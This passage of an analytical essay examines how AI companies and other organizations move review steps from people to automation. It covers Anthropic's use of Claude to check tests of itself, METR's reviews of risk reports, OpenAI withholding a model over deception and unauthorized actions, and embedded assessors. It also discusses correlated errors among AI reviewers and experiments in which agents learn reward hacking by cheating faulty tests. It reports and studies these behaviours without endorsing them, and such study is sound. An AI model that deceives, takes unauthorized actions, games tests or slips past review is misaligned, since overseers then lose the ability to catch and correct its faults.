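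Developers can reduce this risk without giving up the help by having people, or a model from another company, review every change to the evaluation code. They could also rerun the tests on an older model whose score they already know, since an unexplained drop would suggest the test had changed. That check would miss a fault that affected only the new model, such as a time limit that mattered only for long tasks the old model never attempted.

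Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the practice, which outsiders would probably not have discovered. Claude also has a role in assessing risk. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment" after the company's overall assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Claude may catch mistakes as an additional reader, but it cannot give an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

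### When the tests no longer rule anything out

Most of the cases so far involve moving work from people to machines, but Anthropic had to shift one part of its safety assessment from machines to people. One of its danger thresholds was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, since such a model might speed up the development of even more powerful ones. Anthropic had automated tests for this, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer helped rule out the danger.

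A test of dangerous abilities is most reassuring when a model fails it. A model that cannot complete a two-hour research task can hardly replace a researcher. Completing the task does not show that the model can do the rest of the job, so the developer then needs a harder test. Building one takes time, and the next model may pass it within months.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. The median participant thought the model roughly doubled their productivity. These experienced staff use the model every day and may notice weaknesses that a test does not measure, such as losing track of a project's purpose after a week.

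In its review of the February 2026 risk report, which used the survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This mistake matters because unanimity was the most persuasive part of the result. It makes little difference to the statistics, since even if all 16 had answered "no" and were a random sample of the technical staff, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

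METR had its own reason to distrust such surveys. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be bad at estimating how much they help. Anthropic would also face stricter safety requirements if its staff said "yes". Nobody has shown that this affected their answers, but a careful survey would have someone outside the company collect them anonymously.

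When a decision is returned to people, they may still make it without careful judgment. For a more careful judgment, Anthropic could have asked its staff to assign the model a month of real research and had reviewers grade the results without knowing who produced them. That would cost much more than a questionnaire, and a fast release schedule leaves little time for it.

### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

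METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. The first concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed two versions of it, dated February 11 and March 3. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR found the evidence generally clearly represented but wanted more analysis in some places.

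It was more critical of the others:

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on automated research, February report | Catastrophic risk is very low | Yes, partly because of evidence from after the model's release | The survey provides little evidence, and the argument overlooks AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it |
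| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, August report | Catastrophic risk is low | Yes, as a best guess | The report is "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| METR on automated research, August report | Catastrophic risk is low | Yes | Anthropic's models may already have crossed the early warning threshold |

METR thus agreed each time that the risk was low, but often for reasons other than the ones Anthropic emphasized. Based on the February report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research. It accepted that conclusion because its own tests had since found that the model could not do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported that it could. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, likewise attributed the low risk mainly to the limits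 of the models' abilities rather than to safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

The August report also shows how much judgment goes into such an assessment. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight main claims, many worded in terms such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". People have to choose those phrases after weighing different kinds of evidence, since no test produces them, and two careful readers could choose differently.

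METR's access to Anthropic's material varied between reviews. For the February report on automated research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The misalignment review relied on the internal risk report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication but removed nothing from it, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviews of Opus 4.6 came out after the model's release, so they could not have affected the decision to release it.

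### A threshold of two

The dispute over the August report concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company treated a doubling of the pace as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

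Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out the uncertainty that mattered most to anyone asking whether the company had crossed the threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. People still have to decide what to measure and what to do when the result is close, even though a numerical threshold looks mechanical.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question in more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the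 rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main measurement, a combined score from many tests, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

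Faster progress also makes each review outdated sooner. METR's review of the August report covered models as of July 15 and appeared on November 5, about 16 weeks later. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it once made in more than seven months. METR did not measure whether Anthropic's own reviewers have less time per model, so this is only indirect evidence of pressure on them. But unless those reviewers also work twice as fast, they will have to review less, review later, or automate more of the work.

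### OpenAI holds back a finished model

Even under this pressure, a safety review can stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent than earlier versions, which made it more useful, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorized actions. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, also reported that the model was more deceptive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

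A model's persistence is difficult to judge. A user who asks a model to fix a program wants it to keep trying after the first failure, but not to use a password it finds along the way. A single score could hide this problem, because the same change in behavior could improve results on useful tasks and worsen them on safety tests. Someone had to decide how much unauthorized behavior was acceptable.

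OpenAI's decision to give up a planned commercial release is good evidence that its approval process was more than a formality, at least this time. But the company made that decision two months after the Hugging Face break-in and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a safety failure would have been especially embarrassing. It also had a replacement ready within about two months. A harder test would be a model that failed by a small margin when a competitor was ahead and no replacement was nearly ready.

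### What outside assessors can check

Outside organizations have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says they examined GPT-5 for abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving people and planning laboratory experiments. They usually tested a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal them.

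Embedded assessors are meant to fill this gap by working inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced near-employee-level access for six METR staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar in September, and on November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will send six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the model, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement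 learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

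These assessors can check much more than a user or an ordinary tester can. With access to training data, intermediate versions of a model and records of flagged behavior, METR could find a failure that OpenAI's monitor never reported. Transluce could discover that a test for deception catches only obvious lies. Audit regulators learned to ask what a reviewer had looked for instead of accepting a signature, and Transluce will ask a similar question about automated tests.

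The assessors can learn less from staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a test was rushed might not want the company to know who raised the matter. OpenAI told NPR that the industry does not yet have standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

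Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. In return, Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how removals limit its conclusions, as Mowshowitz reports. This is valuable because readers can at least see where the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a warning may then appear after the release it concerns.

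Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides whether to release a model, so an assessor who finds a serious problem has to persuade them or, later, the public. Assessors are also limited by their scope. If METR examines the largest training run, it might do its job well and still miss a problem that arises in a smaller run or in a change that Claude or another AI made to the test code.

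## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the cases above, the organization that reclassified a review step also stood to save time or money by doing so. The table compares how each one made the change.

| Case | Who drew the line | Test | Pressure | Evidence before the change | Checks afterwards | Can people take the step back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit tests in the UK | Audit firms | Does the tool give the expected output? | Fees, time budgets and deadlines | Pilots | Mostly counts of users | Yes, while staff still know how to do the tests |
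| Mammograms in Sweden | Researchers, then regional health services | AI risk score | Too few radiologists | Randomized trial, though some regions made plans before its main result | Cancers that appear between screenings | Yes, if programs keep enough radiologists |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | A company and a state office | Is the drug on the list, and does the case fit the guidelines? | Too few doctors | Study of urgent-care visits, not renewals | Doctors review every renewal, and later only a sample | Yes, and the state has already removed one drug |
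| Claim denials at Cigna | The insurer | Does the diagnosis match a list? | Cost of each review | Estimates of savings | Appeals, which few patients make | Yes, at about 25,000 hours of doctors' time for two months of denials |
| CrowdStrike's content updates | The company | Is it code or content? | Speed of attackers | Automatic validation and earlier releases | Staged release, but only since the 2024 crash | Customers now control the timing, but nobody has to read each update |
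| Code changes at Meta | The company and its internal organizations | Risk score and a language model's reading | Backlog of AI-written code | Tests of the score on past changes | Revert and incident rates | Yes for single changes, but reviewers already had a backlog |
| Product risk reviews at Meta | The company | Product team's answers to a questionnaire | Speed of launches | None published | Audits, with no published results | Harder since Meta cut more than 100 jobs |
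| Code changes at Anthropic | Engineering and security teams | Share of known issues caught, then a risk classifier | Up to 30,000 changes a day | Comparison with human reviewers, and shadow mode | Revert and incident rates, samples and planted faults | Yes for chosen files, but reading everything could take over 300 people |
| Tests for dangerous abilities at AI developers | Company leaders | Do automated scores reach a preset level? | Competition and frequent releases | Little published | Expert studies and outside reviews | Yes, and Anthropic did so when its tests became too easy |

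Only the Swedish researchers randomly assigned cases to the old and new procedures and counted what each one missed. They could find missed tumors through cancer registries, but software companies have no equivalent record of missed faults. Meta has randomly assigned extra reviewers to some risky changes, but it has not reported a similar trial of the changes it approves automatically.

Almost every organization in the table has the power to return the step to people, but fewer have enough people to do the work. The workload can also grow after automation, as it did about twelvefold at Anthropic between May and the busiest days of September. That growth can make the decision to automate harder to reverse, even if nobody changes the rules or dismisses staff.

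### Four ways a step becomes mechanical

Some organizations decide openly and state their evidence. Swedish health services can cite a trial to support dropping the second reading of most mammograms, and the Claude Code team compared its AI reviewer with human reviewers before it stopped requiring human review of certain files. Utah also decided openly, although its main evidence concerned a different task. Open decisions give critics something specific to dispute. Utah had signed an agreement that treated renewals as routine, so its Medical Licensing Board could challenge that assumption.

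An organization can also relax a risk threshold after a good record, as Meta did when it raised RADAR's threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. That record covers only items below the old threshold, so good results for the safest quarter of changes are weak evidence about the next quarter, which Meta had until then considered too risky to approve automatically. Each relaxation also produces a new record, which can justify another relaxation.

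A low-risk category created for a good reason can grow without anyone having to ask whether the original checks still suit everything in it. CrowdStrike released content updates quickly so that it could respond to attacks, but the category also covered the July 19 file, which was only meant to gather data. Cigna could add a test to its PxDx list whenever the savings looked large enough. Meta first used its risk score to decide which changes should wait during a code freeze, and later found about 20 uses for it.

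An oversight step can also keep its name after people stop doing the work. Cigna's denials still carried a doctor's name, and auditors still initialed tests they had skipped. Nominal review is the hardest of these changes to see from outside, because the records look the same as they would after a real review. Cigna's practice became public only when reporters obtained figures showing that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. Something similar could happen at Anthropic if engineers approve risky changes based on Claude's own explanations, but the company has not published how often they do.

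IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes a study by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers of one mid-sized company. As AI agents submitted more code changes, the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from around 19% to around 84%. The company may have deliberately exempted simple changes, or its engineers may have stopped waiting for one another, and company-wide totals do not show which. Some of the remaining human reviews may also have been nominal.

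### What theories of accidents predict

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how organizations can become less safe without anyone choosing it. It describes three boundaries that limit how people can work. Beyond the first, the organization fails financially; beyond the second, its staff have too much to do; and beyond the third, an accident may happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures tend to move work toward the third boundary.

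Backup defenses can hide this movement. If a factory has four safeguards and one lapses, usually nothing happens, so nobody learns that the other three now matter more. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people, each trying to keep costs down, had decided the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen expects backup defenses to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates.

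The audit surveys fit this theory well, since staff skipped more steps as budgets became unattainable. Meta's product reviews fit it too. Within about eight months, the company gave its privacy teams less power to delay launches, began automating most assessments, and cut review staff. Each change made the remaining safeguards more important. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the predicted drift in a simulation. This confirms that the theory is coherent, but the simulation includes the pressures Rasmussen assumed, so it can't establish that real organizations behave this way.

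In the Swedish trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, which contradicts the assumption that greater efficiency must reduce safety. CrowdStrike fits poorly for a different reason. Its process for content updates had apparently changed little in a decade, so the company had probably been close to the boundary all along rather than drifting toward it.

CrowdStrike also moved back from the boundary after the crash. Rasmussen allows for this, but warns that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps them up, and recommends making the boundary visible instead. One way to do that is to plant known faults, as Anthropic does when it tries to get malicious changes past its AI reviewers. This can reveal how much a reviewer misses before a real fault gets through.

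In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the losses of the US space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Engineers had seen both fatal faults on earlier flights, when seals called O-rings eroded and pieces of foam broke loose. Each time, they examined the problem and judged the shuttle safe to fly, and each safe return strengthened that belief. Vaughan calls this way of getting used to warning signs the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers had reinforced the seals with heat-resistant putty and that their repeated fixes seemed to work.

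Most of the cases here lack a warning that people explained away. CrowdStrike's earlier rules had worked perfectly and RADAR has a good record, so neither provided one. Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 to debug tests of itself comes closer, because the company recognized the danger, judged it small for that model, and expected it to grow. If later models do the same work and nothing visibly goes wrong, staff may come to consider the practice safe without having tested it. Anthropic's published warning makes this less likely, because outsiders can hold the company to it.

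Vaughan also explains why NASA's overseers did not step in. The formal review before each flight was adversarial and open to everyone, but its members depended on the project teams for information. The internal safety staff could not run independent tests, and an outside panel inspected infrequently. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, a term that fits several of the newer cases better than normalization does. Doctronic's reviewing doctors see only what the AI has collected. METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared about 16 weeks after the date it covered.

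According to Vaughan, NASA halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous ones. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though, by the company's own account, the model fell only slightly short of its standard.

Practice can change while the written rule stays the same. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, called this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire*, his study of a 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. His publisher, Princeton University Press, defines the term as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The term fits skipped audit tests well, as it does clinics that renew prescriptions after a brief look. It may also fit Cigna, unless the company designed the process that way from the start.

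Practical drift explains less about the AI companies. Meta and Anthropic changed their written rules, and their software then applied the new ones. Automation may even prevent this kind of drift, because a program doesn't skip steps out of fatigue or haste. The Anthropic agent that asked another agent to push a fix departed from its designers' intentions, but it did so after a single model upgrade rather than gradually.

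In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explains that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Operators of an industrial plant then lose skills they no longer practice, but must take over when something goes wrong, which is when they need those skills most. Watching a reliable machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

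The evidence on lost skill is mixed, since doctors' unassisted performance fell in the Polish colonoscopy study but not in the Norwegian one. The Swedish radiologists did well, but they worked without AI in about half their sessions. This resembles one of Bainbridge's remedies, having operators control the process by hand for part of each shift. Code reviewers are in an easier position than plant operators because they rarely have to act within seconds. Bainbridge's conclusion that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training still seems relevant to Meta, because its remaining risk reviewers get the new and difficult products and have fewer ordinary ones to learn from.

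### Whether small changes can add up to a loss of control

Together, these theories support an argument about companies that use AI to build AI:

1. Each reclassification is defensible by itself.
2. The changes add up, because each check relies on the others to catch what it misses.
3. The same family of models writes code, reviews it, rates its risk and helps test the next model.
4. The people who could notice a problem see less of the work.

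If all four premises hold, a company could lose much of its ability to find and correct faults in its AI systems without anyone deciding to give it up.

The cases mostly support the first premise. The need for consistency is a reasonable defense even of Meta's product risk reviews, though the company has published no accuracy figures for them.

Simple arithmetic supports the second. Suppose a code change has to pass an AI reviewer, automated tests and a monitored release, and each independently misses 10% of faults. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the team behind each check lets its miss rate double to 20% to save time, trusting the other two to catch the rest, the combined miss rate rises eightfold, to 0.8%.

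The third premise matters because the calculation assumes the checks fail independently. Suppose instead that none of the three checks can detect 5% of faults, and that each check misses 10% of the rest.

| Checks | Faults that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three checks with no shared blind spot | 0.1% |
| Three checks with the shared blind spot | 5.1% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same blind spot | 5.0% |
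| The same three, plus a person who misses half of all faults at random | 2.5% |

Adding the person in the last row halves the number of faults that get through, while adding another copy of the machine hardly changes it. This is true even though the person misses more faults than each automated check, which misses only about one in seven. The person helps this much only if their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, which is doubtful when a reviewer relies on the AI to explain the code.

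The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Engineers at Anthropic read a smaller share of the code than they used to, and Meta has fewer people reviewing products. But automated systems keep detailed logs, and embedded assessors can examine training records that no outsider saw before. People may therefore see fewer individual decisions but have better records to search, which helps if they know what to look for.

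### Whether AI reviewers share errors with AI authors

Most of the evidence on how much models' blind spots overlap comes from tasks simpler than reviewing a company's code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this weakens a panel of AI judges choosing the better of two answers. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides roughly as much information as

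*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges based on five small models had a correlation of 0.206, so they were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. Three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

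Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, because their errors were about as similar as those of models from one company. Adding weaker models to the three leading ones made the errors more independent but lowered the panel's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different type of AI, built for scoring, tended to be wrong in the same places as language models.

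AI-written programs also fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure dropped below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

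Human programmers have the same weakness. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote a missile-defense program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 AI-written versions and a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. These shared errors made the extra versions less useful, but letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

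Song (2026) tested AI review more directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 programs and documents by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. The mixed pair's advantage may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song could not confirm that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited.

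In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer could rewrite a program but not run it. The table gives the share of 116 programs that passed all their tests.

| Author | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Using a different reviewer improved one model's programs and made the other's worse, so a different reviewer does not guarantee improvement. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it repaired three and broke three. Claude's self-review is the closest arrangement to Anthropic's, but Anthropic also runs conventional tests, and its reviewers flag faults for someone to fix instead of replacing the program.

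*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, but accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. It proposes requiring agreement among several agents, which could use different models. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that even when several reviewers agree, if they all work from the same incomplete requirements, they can all approve a program that meets the requirements but not the users' needs.

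In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent made it about six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values on demand instead of storing them, and the program still passed every correctness test. Nobody had thought to write down that the program must keep whatever data users put in it. Similarly, CrowdStrike's validator checked the faulty rule against a definition that was wrong. A reviewer from another company would have caught either fault only by questioning what it had been given.

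AI agents can also pick up bad practices from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet the record of those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, still spread the method, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated.

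The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary work. They do suggest that agents that read a wrongly approved code change could follow its example. Faults in a codebase might then become more alike over time, even if the company used several models.

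### Replies to the argument

Most of Anthropic's code changes used to get no substantive comments, and Cigna's doctors did not open the files. People who favor automation can therefore argue that companies are giving up very little, because human review was already weak. This argument is strong for faults that a hurried person would probably miss, such as a subtle bug in a long change or one mismatched invoice among thousands. It is weaker for faults that all the AI checks miss, where even a mediocre human reviewer can make a large difference. It also doesn't cover unexpected behavior. When one Claude agent asked another to push a fix, a required human review stopped it, although the designers had not foreseen the request.

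A better reply may be that people review more carefully when they have fewer items to review. Sweden kept two radiologists for each of the riskiest 7% of mammograms, and in one Meta test the half of code changes rated safer contained only 11.5% of the changes that caused incidents. Krentsel and colleagues also recommend reserving human attention for changes that have serious consequences, rest on uncertain assumptions, or are hard to reverse. Selecting items by risk works for faults that resemble past ones, which a risk score can learn to recognize, but fails when a dangerous change looks routine, such as a new time limit that makes a model seem less capable in a safety test. The reply also depends on reviewers using the time they save to check riskier items, which Meta has not measured.

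Companies can also limit harm by releasing changes gradually and undoing those that go wrong. This is the best response to faults that appear quickly and do reversible damage. A staged release would have spared most of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed. Rollback helps much less with a hidden security hole, and it cannot recover stolen medical records or help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

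Some faults in AI development are also hard to undo. If a bug in training code goes unnoticed for a month, reverting the code will not repair a model already trained with it. The company may have to retrain the model, which by then may have written or approved thousands of other changes. Undoing what an agent has learned from its teammates may be easier. In Vaid's experiments, among agents who saw a cheat accepted and stayed in the same conversation, 70% broke the rule on the next problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.
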